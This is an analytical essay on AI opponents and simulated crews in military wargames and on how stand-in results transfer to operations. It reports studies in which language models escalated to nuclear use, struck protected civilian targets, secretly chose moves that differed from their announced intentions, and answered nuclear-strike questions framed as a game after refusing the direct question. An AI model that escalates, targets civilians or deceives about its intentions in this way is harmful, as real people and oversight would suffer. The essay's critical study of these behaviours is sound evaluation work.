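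The US Marine Corps is trying out an AI opponent against volunteers. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that service members, government civilians and contractors could apply to play online against software from the company Strategy Robot. The games use the simulation Command Professional Edition and involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups. According to the Marine Corps, the AI anticipates its opponents and adapts rather than following a script. The tournament was scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, and no results were public in early December.

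The tournament could show whether such an opponent beats military players and which of their mistakes it exploits. To test whether a decision aid helps them, the organisers would also need to have comparable players face the AI with and without the aid. The announcement mentions an AI tool only for reviewing games afterwards.

### Thousands of games before people sit down

The main argument for AI players is scale. James Moorhouse, an Australian wargamer, explains in Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) that human games cost so much that they usually get only one or two runs with one group of players. AI players can run a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions, enemy actions and dice rolls. Organisers can first see the range of outcomes, then use their few human players to explore the branches that matter.

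Running many more games with AI players would help most with finding rare failures. If a tool's plans lead to disaster in one game out of 100, two games with human players have only a 2 per cent chance of revealing it, while 300 games with AI players have a 95 per cent chance. That assumes the AI players can produce the disaster.

*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, describes existing wargame software in which language models play allies and adversaries, assist human players and invent new developments during the game.

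Many wargamers doubt that we can learn much about people from the results. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, so a game between language models provides data only about language models. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that a model doesn't hold a grudge against the facilitator, have favourites among the players or forget things the way people do.

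Running the game more times doesn't answer this objection, because every run of one model shares the same biases. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Human players have biases too, but these differ from one player to the next and partly cancel out.

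### Why the models launched nuclear weapons

Much of the evidence on language models as players comes from simulated crises. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run imaginary countries. According to Discover Magazine, the same model played every country in a given game. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and Xu and colleagues found much the same in 12 newer models in 2025.

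Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that they found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

Payne then had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games, as Panda and Reddie report, and no model chose to give way or withdraw.

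Deadlines had a large effect on who won. In games without a deadline, Claude won all six of its games against the other models and GPT-5.2 lost all four. With a deadline, Claude won two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. (These counts are calculated from the published percentages and head-to-head scores.) An organiser looking for the toughest available enemy might have picked Claude after using only open-ended scenarios, or GPT-5.2 after using only scenarios with deadlines.

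Panda and Reddie suspect the training text, since published writing on nuclear strategy has much more to say about threats and resolve than about backing down. League and Dawson suspect the rules of the game. They ran a border crisis between two nuclear powers in three versions, a few times each:

- When both sides set their own aims, they avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations.
- When Red also received new tactical nuclear weapons, both sides again found a way out, this time without demonstrations.
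- When Red received an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

The last step suggests that the objective mattered, but a few runs can't establish that. League and Dawson also let players write their own moves, while Payne's players chose from a menu, so the two sets of games differ in more than the objective. League and Dawson propose an experiment that would use one version of one model in one scenario, and vary both whether players write their moves or choose them from a menu and whether they choose their goals or are assigned them. They estimate it would take a few hundred runs.

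### Half the menu was air strikes

Increasing the number of aggressive options on a menu of actions can by itself make aggression more likely. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) measured how often language models chose targets that the laws of war protect. Six imaginary nations, all played by the same model, fought an air conflict over 14 turns. On each turn, a nation chose three actions from a menu of 30. The menu included 15 strikes, five of them on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Each model played 30 simulations.

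| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |

In each simulation, six nations take three actions on each of 14 turns, making 252 choices. Picking at random would produce 42 civilian strikes. All three models chose far fewer, but a lawful staff would choose none. The models also chose more harmful strikes as the conflict went on. The expected casualties from an average strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a power station, rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

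The figures also show why repetition is useful. Gemini attacked civilian targets in only five of its 30 simulations, but averaged more than five such strikes across those five. A tester who ran three simulations would have a 58 per cent chance of seeing no such strikes.

Drinkall acknowledges that the number of strikes on the menu may have encouraged aggression. The experiment also had no human players, so it doesn't show whether officers given the same menu would have done better. The models can still be compared with each other because they all had the same menu, though only some of the differences were statistically significant.

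The wording of a prompt affects a model's choices, as does the menu of options. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a game about sovereignty over Greenland, a prompt that suggested coercion raised the share of escalatory choices from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine in the study answered when the same decision was a move in a board game. A tester who asked only the direct question could conclude that a model would never recommend a launch.

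A prompt can also make a model too cautious. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 defence attachés and other senior officers from NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the crisis, which began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters. When Norway tried to board it, the AI blocked the approach with armed coastguard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. The attachés disagreed about whether to press on, the kind of dilemma a good human Red team would try to create.

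Experts on Russia thought this enemy was too logical and measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat, and its operations ran without the delays, corruption and bad information that hamper real Russian ones. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation, and partly to language models' tendency towards consensus. The prompt also left out Russia's military intelligence service. The AI made factual errors too, such as offering Poland better terms on Russian gas shipments that Poland doesn't receive.

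Payne's models nearly always used nuclear weapons, while this one never threatened to. The two games used different models, scenarios and instructions, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the different outcomes. Neither game is evidence of how AI in general behaves in a crisis, let alone how Russia would behave.

### How closely the models match people

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the same briefings and options as groups of students in four crisis exercises. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent.

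Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would agree about 17 to 33 per cent of the time. By the second round, the models matched the students hardly better than chance. Part of the drop may reflect the mix of exercises, since the wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement, had only one round. The study doesn't report how often two groups of students would agree with each other. If that figure were 35 per cent, the models' results would look much better.

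*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, offers some evidence on the other side. It reports that tabletop exercises supported a conclusion from AI games that nuclear use is most plausible when the threat is critical but not existential. But models and people can agree on a general pattern like this and still choose different actions on a given turn. One analyst's comparison is also fairly weak evidence, especially if the same person designed both the exercises and the AI games.

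A model can also fail at the mechanics of a game. On 28 November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway ran its first AI-enabled wargame experiment, Frontlines of Rasputitsa. *From Strategy to Code* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2025) describes its three phases. In the first, AI played a complete wargame without people and produced a coherent narrative, but made critical procedural errors. In the second, people played with AI help and found that it explained the rules well but applied them less accurately. In the third, the organisers gave the AI the rules in a structured format, and it followed them much better.

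The centre published no error rates or numbers of runs. The improvement is plausible, but the people had also had a session's practice by the last phase. The first phase is a warning that a fluent account of a battle can hide illegal moves. If an AI enemy moves a ship twice in one turn, a staff may lose for reasons unrelated to its plan or its tools. Ordinary software should therefore check every move against the rules.

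### Simulated crews

When a shortage of battle managers leaves organisers with only six real crews, they could have 500 simulated ones use a planning tool overnight. The simulated crews would have to match real ones in when they trust the tool, what they overlook and how they behave when tired or rushed, because an experiment on a human-AI team mostly measures these things.

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested a simple case of using language models in place of people. In an earlier experiment, 50 people had read the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The questions covered five subjects, and the AI sounded sure, fairly sure or unsure. Wang and Hu put the same questions to language models. When the AI sounded unsure about philosophy, 6 per cent of people relied on it. One small model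 did so 73 per cent of the time, and two others never did.

Larger models did better, but even the best was off from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points. Assuming that the subject made no difference would have given a smaller error, 4.6 points, and repeating the experiment with the same number of people would give an error of about 3.5 points.

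Newer models may come closer, but other results are also discouraging. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) found that GPT-4o did not accurately reproduce the behaviour of 30 people, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found simulated users unreliable for testing AI agents. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) presents software that simulates whole teams, but its study covered 12 likely users' views on the software's ease of use and promise and did not examine whether the simulated teams matched real ones.

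An error of 22.5 points would be larger than many of the benefits that organisers hope to measure. A simulated crew would also probably remember all 20 pages of a briefing like the one in DASH 3, so the baseline would not include the forgetting that held back the real operators. If the crew and the planning tool run on the same language model, the crew may approve the tool's mistakes because it makes the same ones.

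### Checking an AI player

Organisers can find out fairly cheaply whether an AI player's behaviour comes from the set-up:

1. Keep one version of the model throughout, and change the goal, the menu and the deadline one at a time.
2. Halve the number of strikes on the menu, and see whether the model still chooses as many.
3. Reword the prompt and shuffle the options, as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) does for every question, so that a preference for the first option doesn't look like a preference for war.
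4. Repeat the games with models from other companies.
5. Change the facts so that a familiar answer becomes wrong. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened.
6. Have several groups of people play a sample of the same games, and compare the model with each group and the groups with one another.

The human games in the last check are the most expensive, and how much they matter depends on what the AI enemy is used for. An AI enemy doesn't have to resemble a real one to find a weakness in the tool. If games against it show that the tool always takes the northern route, the developers can confirm this by reading the tool's plans, and an officer can judge whether a real enemy would notice. Failing to find a weakness proves much less, because a cleverer or more unusual enemy might still find one.

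AI players also suit rehearsals, in which organisers look for broken rules, impossible timings and scenarios that one side always wins. They can put pressure on human players, as ChatGPT did with the attachés, provided someone checks their facts. The evidence doesn't support using them to predict what a particular government would do, or counting simulated crews as extra crews when calculating how much a tool helps a staff.

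## Does a result from an unclassified stand-in hold in operations?

Even an experiment with real crews, a fair baseline, careful graders and an enemy that learns may measure only how much a tool helps on the stand-in. Transfer means that the effect also appears in operations, which is much the same as Kass's last requirement, relating the result to actual operations. The Air Force has published no test of transfer for any DASH tool, so the evidence has to come from the differences between the two settings and from other fields.

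### What changes on the real network

In this table, "raises" means that the stand-in makes the tool look more useful than it would be in operations.

| Difference | Effect on the measured benefit | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and sensor data | Raises it | Officers can't use the figures they know by heart, while software reads invented figures as easily as real ones |
| Data quality | Could do either | Tidy data suits the software but also spares the staff a lot of sorting and retyping |
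| Familiarity with systems | Mostly raises it | The staff in the baseline run works on strange equipment, though crews are new to the AI tool as well |
| Mix of problems | Raises it if the test has more unfamiliar problems than operations do | Unaided staffs do worst on problems they have never trained for |
| Authority to act | Raises it | Players can often act at once, while a real staff may have to wait for permission however fast it plans |
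| Consequences | Raises the time saved; unclear for quality | People check a plan for longer if a mistake could kill someone, but real danger may also make unaided staffs do worse |
| Enemy adaptation | Raises it | A real enemy can study the tool's habits and feed it false data |

These directions are inferences, and nobody has measured the size of the effects. Most of the differences make the tool look better than it would in operations, but one large effect in the other direction could outweigh several small ones.

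The effect of data quality is the hardest to predict. Suppose a tool cuts planning from 19 minutes to 1, roughly as in DASH 3, not counting the time people need to check the plan. On a real network, staff without the tool might need another 10 minutes to retype data from separate systems. A tool that reads those systems directly would then save 28 minutes instead of 18. But the company behind the best DASH 3 tool had put all the data into a consistent form beforehand. If staff needed 25 minutes to do that for each new problem, planning would take 26 minutes with the tool and 29 without it, a saving of 3 minutes.

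Designers can't easily add the confusion of real operations to a game. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said in a talk that the fog of war, even on one's own side, "is not something we really know how to incorporate". He suggested that AI personas of commanders and operators might help (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

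Planning is only part of the delay when an action also needs a commander's approval. Colonel Ohlund, quoted by Henley after the MASH experiment of May 2026, said that an air battle manager has no authority to carry out a space or cyber action and instead prepares options for the commander. If the commander takes 40 minutes to approve one, the same tool shortens the whole process from 59 minutes to 41, a cut of 31 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for planning alone. Clearer options might also speed up approval, but organisers would have to include the approving commander in the experiment to find out.

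### The case for transfer

The people who run DASH have good reasons to expect their results to hold in operations. Merging reports, remembering the rules of engagement and checking whether a fighter has enough fuel are the same kinds of work whether the figures are secret or invented. If a tool can search every combination of fighter and tanker in a game, it should still be able to do so when the fighter's range changes from 900 kilometres to 1,100.

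The operators are real battle managers, and the people who write the scenarios have more than 50 years' combined experience of command and control, according to Henley. Operations may also involve more data, more simultaneous emergencies and more fatigue than a two-week event. All of these impair people more than software, so a stand-in could understate the benefit of AI support.

First Lieutenant Abby Warner, a Space Force electromagnetic warfare officer at MASH, said that "our decision-making headaches are similar across domains". Lieutenant Colonel Corey Ellsworth of the Air Force's cross-functional team called the software "directly translatable" to the Navy, Marine Corps and Army.

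After the July 2026 DASH, Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory made the broadest claim, saying the laboratory's data and observations confirmed that a battle manager's fundamental mental challenges are "domain-agnostic". Airmen and Guardians both have to combine large amounts of complex data and set priorities under intense time pressure.

### Equal demands, unequal benefits

Frost may well be right, but Henley's account gives no measurements to support the claim, and the July experiment looks like a weak test of it. Airmen and Guardians worked in one crew on the same scenarios, so they would have faced similar demands even if their usual jobs were quite different. The claim also compares only domains with one another, so it does not address whether an unclassified room makes the same demands as an operational network.

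Even if two staffs face identical demands, the tool can help one more than the other, because the benefit depends on how well each does without it. Suppose an air staff and a space staff both have to rank ten emergencies in five minutes, and both make sound decisions 85 per cent of the time with the tool. Without it, the air staff's rate is 50 per cent and the space staff's is 80 per cent, because the space staff already has good software for predicting orbits. The tool therefore raises the air staff's rate by 35 percentage points and the space staff's by only 5. If the tool's satellite positions are six hours old, it might make the space staff's decisions worse.

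C3Fire, the firefighting game, provides a real example, since its satellite-positioning display helped students but made no overall difference to municipal professionals.

Shared demands are still a good reason to try a tool in a new domain, and perhaps to expect some benefit. To expect an equal benefit, organisers would also need to know that the new staff performs about as well without the tool as the original staff did, and that the tool works about as well with the new data.

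### Correcting for the mix of problems

Organisers can correct for one of the differences, the mix of problems, with simple arithmetic. If the benefit depends only on the type of problem, *z*, then:

operational benefit = sum over all *z* of (benefit on type *z*) × (share of type *z* in operations)

Statisticians call this reweighting. Suppose an invented tool adds 40 points of viability on unfamiliar problems and 5 on routine ones. In the test, 80 per cent of the problems are unfamiliar, while in operations only 20 per cent are:

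test: 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5 = 33 points

operations: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12 points

The quality of the tool and the crews is the same in both lines, but the average benefit has fallen by almost two-thirds because the mix has changed.

Nobody knows the mix of problems in a future war, but organisers can calculate how common unfamiliar problems would have to be to justify using the tool. If a commander would use it only for a gain of at least 15 points, unfamiliar problems have to make up at least 29 per cent of the work. Experienced officers can usefully debate whether the share would be that high.

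Breaking Defense reported that DASH 3 included both standard Air Force tasks and more obscure ones. The Air Force has published only overall viability figures. Separate figures for the two kinds of task would let others do this calculation.

The answer is correct only under these assumptions:

- apart from the mix of problems, nothing that affects the benefit differs between the test and operations;
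- the test included every type of problem that occurs in operations;
- the organisers know how common each type is in operations;
- introducing the tool doesn't change the mix.

Messy data could easily break the assumption that only the mix of problems differs. Suppose it cuts the benefit from 40 points to 10 on unfamiliar problems and from 5 to −5 on routine ones. If half the operational problems of each type come with messy data, the average benefits are 25 and 0 points, and the overall operational benefit is 5 points instead of 12. If half of all problems still have messy data but these include every unfamiliar one, the overall benefit is 3 points. Organisers therefore need to know how often each combination of problem type and data quality occurs in operations.

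A type of problem that the test left out can matter more than its share suggests. Suppose a tenth of operational problems involve an enemy who feeds the tool false tracks, which the test never included, and the tool's average benefit on the rest is 12 points. Its average benefit on the untested problems could in principle be anywhere from −100 to 100 points, so its overall benefit could range from about 1 to 21 points.

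Having the tool may also change the mix of problems a staff faces. If the tool makes multi-domain planning easier, commanders may ask for more of it, which would raise the share of unfamiliar problems.

Reweighting also makes an estimate less precise when the test concentrated on problems that are rare in operations. Suppose staffs with and without the tool each wrote 100 independent plans, 80 for unfamiliar problems and 20 for routine ones. The tool raised the share of viable plans from 45 to 85 per cent on unfamiliar problems and from 85 to 90 per cent on routine ones. If 80 per cent of operational problems are routine, the reweighted estimate is a gain of 12 points with a standard error of about 8.5, so the whole gain could be due to chance. Including more routine problems in the test would make the estimate more precise.

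Social scientists also use reweighting to make the participants in one experiment resemble those in another. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, warn that it can adjust only for measured differences. They doubt, for instance, that anyone could convincingly reweight Canadian students in a bribery experiment to resemble temporary workers in Burkina Faso. Officers who volunteer for an AI experiment are a less extreme case, but they may be keener on AI than their colleagues, and personnel records won't include that.

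### Psychology's record

Military experimenters have very few results from stand-ins that they can compare with results from operations, but psychologists have hundreds of comparisons between the laboratory and the field. In 1999 Craig Anderson and colleagues compared laboratory and field effects on 38 topics from 21 meta-analyses and found that their sizes had a correlation of 0.73. Greg Mitchell extended the comparison in 2012 to 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses. The Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab* reports that agreement was again high overall, but that in 30 of the 217 pairs the effect went in the opposite direction in the field.

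Effects can differ in size between the laboratory and the field even when the correlation between the two is high. If every effect were exactly half as large in the field, the correlation would still be 1. In Anderson and colleagues' data, the effect of goal difficulty on performance was 0.62 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.44 in the field. The tendency to work less hard in a group was 0.47 in the laboratory and 0.25 in the field.

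*Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science* found the same shrinkage in 203 pairs of laboratory and field results about work. The average effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the laboratory and 0.14 in the field. The rankings of the effects from weakest to strongest in the two settings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.61. It is therefore unwise to assume that a 20-point benefit in the laboratory will be 20 points elsewhere. The ratio of the two averages is a poor guide to how much the benefit of an AI tool would shrink, because the pairs cover a wide range of relationships at work and few are likely to resemble a staff using planning software.

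In Mitchell's comparison, laboratory results about the workplace held up best, and those from social psychology reversed most often. Mitchell thinks this may be because workplace psychologists try to copy the job, while social psychologists try to produce the same thoughts and feelings with different materials. If so, results from a stand-in like DASH, with its tankers and missiles, should transfer better than results from a simulated forest fire. That would count against the view that psychological fidelity matters more than physical fidelity.

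Another explanation, from the British Psychological Society, is that social psychology laboratories report many more small effects, which can reverse direction more easily than large ones. Mitchell found that large laboratory effects held up more reliably than medium or small ones. This is mildly encouraging for a tool with a large measured advantage, as long as the advantage didn't come mainly from the choice of problems.

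Coppock and Green reanalysed 12 recent comparisons in the social sciences and again found a correlation of 0.73 between laboratory and field results, but they caution that the sample is selective because researchers choose which experiments to pair and which results to publish. Topics with enough studies for a meta-analysis are probably those where the laboratory work went well. No comparable body of studies exists for a new kind of software. Mitchell advises judging external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting".

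### What simulations get right

When organisers use a combat simulation to play out a staff's plans, the simulation's errors add to those of the stand-in. Analysts commonly trust simulations to show which of two options is better, but have much less trust in their estimates of the difference.

In *Estimating Relative Combat Effectiveness Using Simulations*, Evensen, Halsør and Bentsen (2022) think simulations can usually rank two options more confidently than they can estimate either one's chance of success. This is their professional judgement from comparing weapons and force structures at Norway's defence research establishment, and they do not report how often such rankings prove correct.

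One reason to distrust the absolute figures is that simulations of individual vehicles and soldiers tend to produce heavier losses than history records. They leave out much of the friction and human side of combat, so simulated operations run too smoothly. In *The Stress of Battle* (2006), the British analyst David Rowland concluded that soldiers shot about ten times worse in live operations than in realistic exercises, and about ten times worse in those exercises than on a firing range.

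An error that affects two options equally does not change their ranking, but some errors favour one option. Evensen and colleagues found that simulations without small folds in the ground make it difficult to take cover, which favours long-range direct-fire weapons. A planning tool that often recommends such weapons would look better in these simulations than it should.

The obvious check is to simulate a past battle. The Dupuy Institute's *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (2017) sets a demanding standard for a valid model, which must consistently reproduce who won, the rate of losses and the rate of advance in several historical battles.

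The Dupuy Institute tested a combat model on eight battles fought since the Second World War, and the model predicted the winner in seven. To get this result, the analysts gave the better-trained side a combat effectiveness factor, usually about 2. They concluded that the model could predict the winner of a modern battalion-level battle more than 90 per cent of the time. But seven out of eight is 88 per cent, and a model that was right only 60 per cent of the time would do at least that well in about one such test in ten. The test did not cover the accuracy of predicted losses or rates of advance.

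Herington, Lane and colleagues (2002), in *Representation of Historical Events in a Military Campaign Simulation Model*, compared a British model called COMAND with the Falklands war of 1982. COMAND represents sensors, communications and commanders' decisions as well as combat. Over 160 runs, they found that simulated ship and aircraft losses were "in good agreement" with the real ones.

But they had adjusted the inputs to fit what happened. The model couldn't ground aircraft in bad weather, so they lengthened the time Argentine aircraft spent between flights until the number of sorties matched the historical record. Argentine patrol aircraft kept flying through British fighter patrols and getting shot down, so they added a fictional air base with a safer route. These adjustments were sensible, but they required knowing how the war went, so nobody can make them for a war that hasn't happened.

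Daniels and Petty also changed weapon and unit settings when they recreated 73 Easting, a tank battle of the 1991 Gulf War. They said they were not testing how well the unmodified model reproduced the battle. Even a model that matches a battle without adjustment can mislead, because two errors may cancel each other out. Rohrer points out in *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming* that a realistic outcome does not confirm each simplifying assumption.

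The historical record gives some reason to trust the direction of a simulation's result more than its numbers, but much of that record comes from models that analysts had fitted to the known outcome.

### When the war came afterwards

A few wargames were played before the wars they simulated, which is a fairer test. In the two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Marine Corps University ran a four-day game about such an invasion. *The Wargame Before the War* (Lacey, Barrick and Barrick, 2022) compares the game with the situation on the fifth day of the real war.

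The game's ground campaign matched the real one well. In both, Russian armour tried to bypass Kharkiv, forces closed in on Kyiv, and the fastest advance came from Crimea. The air campaign did not match, although the number of Russian strikes in the first 24 hours was almost the same. In the game, the Russian players aimed every strike at Ukraine's air force and air defences, and had virtually wiped out the air force by the third day. Russia spread its real strikes over many kinds of target, and on the fifth day Ukraine was reportedly still flying more than 30 sorties a day.

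If someone had used that game to test an AI tool for Ukrainian air planners, the tool might have looked useless, because the planners would have had hardly any aircraft left by the third day. The game was right about the amount of force and the main lines of advance, but wrong about how many Ukrainian aircraft would survive, which the test would have depended on.

The comparison is also generous. Lacey and colleagues ran the game and played both sides, so they were judging their own work, and they note that players had discussed some of the moves that didn't occur in the game. Five days is also early in a war.

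In mid-2022, RAND researchers met to discuss their own games about a Russian attack on the Baltic states. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the real Russian army was less well trained and equipped than expected, had supply problems from very early on, and became stuck in a far longer war than the games had often shown. The games concerned a different war, and their designers had assumed that Moscow would prepare more seriously to fight NATO, so these differences don't make the games failed forecasts. But they do show how much a result can depend on the enemy's competence, and a tool that helps a staff survive a perfectly organised attack may add little against a disorganised one.

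The best-known success has a similar gap. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, said that the Naval War College's games had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. But the Americans did not realise until 1943 that Japan had a torpedo with about the range of a cruiser's guns, so the games' designers could not have included it in the rules, even with access to secret American data.

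### The same crews at three levels of secrecy

The most direct way to measure transfer is to run the same experiment on the stand-in and on the real network. The US Navy has a proposal that comes close. Wong, Bennett and colleagues, in *Addressing Challenges of Human-AI Teaming Experiments using Naval AI Systems*, plan experiments on two prototypes, including one that helps staffs replan missions for uncrewed vehicles. They suggest three kinds of scenario:

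- an open one about disaster relief;
- a controlled one, which is unclassified but not public, about defending a base in realistic geography with hypothetical Navy forces;
- a classified one, taken from training scenarios that Navy schools already use.

They also suggest three groups of participants. College students would play many runs, Navy civilians would bring subject knowledge, and active-duty sailors would bring real experience. The sailors would then check promising results from the larger groups. This is a practical answer to the shortage of sailors, and the open scenario avoids the problems of secrecy.

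Comparing a tool's benefit in an unclassified stand-in with its benefit in a classified setting would not by itself measure how well the result transfers. If students used the tool for disaster relief and sailors used it in a classified battle, a difference in how much it helped could come from the people, the problem or the network. The measure of success might also change, since Wong and colleagues point out that the best outcome depends on the scenario and what the commander wants.

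Organisers could solve this by having the same crews use the same version of the tool in all three settings, on problems with the same structure. The fast vessel and the convoy could appear in each, with invented weapons and waters in the open version and real ones in the classified version. Each crew would play with and without the tool at every level, six runs in all, in an order that varied between crews. The results might look like these invented ones:

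| Scenario | Viable plans without the tool | Viable plans with the tool | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 50% | 85% | 35 points |
| Controlled | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| Classified | 75% | 85% | 10 points |

Here the tool works equally well everywhere, but the crews need it less when they have their own systems and weapons. The benefit would also shrink to 10 points if crews without the tool stayed at 50 per cent while crews with it fell from 85 to 60. The developers would then need to find the fault in the tool or its data, and they might be able to repair it.

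Twelve crews might be enough to detect a large change in benefit between the open and classified scenarios. If the drop varied between crews with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average drop would have a standard error of about 4.3 points. An average drop of 25 points would be obvious, but one of 5 could be chance. Organisers could also play the open scenario on the classified network, since unclassified data can generally be moved there, though secret data can't be moved the other way. That would separate the effect of familiar systems from the effect of real weapons data.

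Such experiments are rare because organisers would have to go through the slow software approvals and clearances that unclassified sites avoid, and keep the tool unchanged until the last run.

However, the Air Force is well placed to try it. According to a caption published with Henley's account of the July 2026 DASH, the government's software was built for a "straightforward transition" to classified networks. If a tool does move to one, the organisers could invite the same crews back to play a matched scenario with and without it, before anyone improves the tool.

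Crews on a classified network would still be playing a game. They would have their own systems and real weapons data, but nobody would die if they approved a bad plan. They would also have no other command to ask for permission and no enemy that had spent months studying the tool, unless the organisers added them.

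## From the experiment to the operational network

Playing matched scenarios on open and classified networks would show whether a tool that helps on one still helps on the other. The tool would still have to work with other units' software, when used by ordinary staff and against a real enemy. The steps towards use don't always happen in order, so a unit may receive an AI tool before the official testers have evaluated it.

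### Five stages

The stopping conditions in this table are suggestions, not Pentagon policy.

| Stage | What it can newly reveal | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified trial | Whether crews do better with the tool on invented data | Crews do no better with it, or approve dangerous plans because it suggested them |
| Classified integration | Whether it can read real data and run on a restricted network | It misreads messages, or drops them without warning |
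| Exercise with fielded systems | Whether it works with other units' software, broken links and real chains of approval | Crews can't carry on when it fails |
| Operational test | Whether an ordinary unit can do its job with the version it will receive | The unit fails at a main mission, or the tested version differs from the delivered one in ways nobody has checked |
| Use | Rare failures, changing data and an enemy that adapts | Errors exceed a limit set in advance, or nobody records them |

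For example, a tool that plans how to stop the fast vessel might assign a fighter and a tanker in the unclassified trial. On the classified network, it may leave out the tanker because it cannot read the tanker schedule. In an exercise, it may never receive a Marine unit's sighting of the vessel.

Code from a DASH event may not reach the operational network. SIGNAL Media reports that findings from DASH and the squadron's other experiments go into the requirements for the Department of the Air Force's Battle Network. The software that staffs eventually receive may therefore be a different product from the one that scored 97 per cent, and would need to be tested separately.

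### Exercises with working command systems

The Air Force holds twice-yearly "capstone" events for tools that units could have soon, whereas DASH explores future concepts. DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* describes the event held at Nellis Air Force Base from 17 to 21 November 2025. The squadron that runs the DASH simulations led it, and participants came from all the main US services and from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

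In one set of missions, staff had to replan quickly as circumstances changed. In the other, they attacked targets with air, land, sea and cyber forces. They used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI-supported command software, and Maverick, a tool meant to automate "match effectors", the function that DASH 2 had tested earlier that year. The organisers added more numerous and more capable threats, bad weather, shortages of aircraft and weapons, and air base closures.

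The most specific finding was that the Marines, Army and Air Force pass different types of data in different formats, so staff had to standardise the data within Maven. They also got Maven to accept J-series messages, a standard military format for tactical data. A trial in which every team receives the same prepared files would not reveal such data problems.

Lieutenant Colonel Finney said the AI support enabled faster and more accurate decisions, but DefenseScoop's account gives no times, error rates or baseline. The same squadron had tested the same function twice in one year, once with experimental tools and once with near-term ones, so comparable figures from both tests would have been very useful.

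The US Army's Project Convergence revealed more mundane problems. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes the 4th Infantry Division fighting a simulated battle across 1,000 square miles of the Mojave Desert. The soldiers used Next Generation Command and Control, a platform with more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform when connections failed. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. In recent testing, monitoring software had also detected one application behaving oddly and isolated it.

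An earlier version of the tablet software made troops repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, a problem that designers in a Las Vegas office are unlikely to foresee. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the division, called the platform "ready but not done".

### What the official testers find

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether units can fight with new systems in realistic conditions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates the testing behind 26 evaluations as adequate in 16 cases, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. Reasons for the lower ratings included fielding systems early without operational testing and testing systems that did not represent the fielded ones.

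The office could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems. It found four effective, four partially effective and three not effective. Over the previous nine years it had found 89 of 167 systems effective, or 53 per cent. If that rate still held, chance alone would produce four or fewer effective systems out of 11 about one year in five.

The office oversees everything from trucks to missiles, so these figures don't predict how AI planning tools will perform. But systems seldom reach an operational test unless someone already believes they work, and about half of those tested still fall short.

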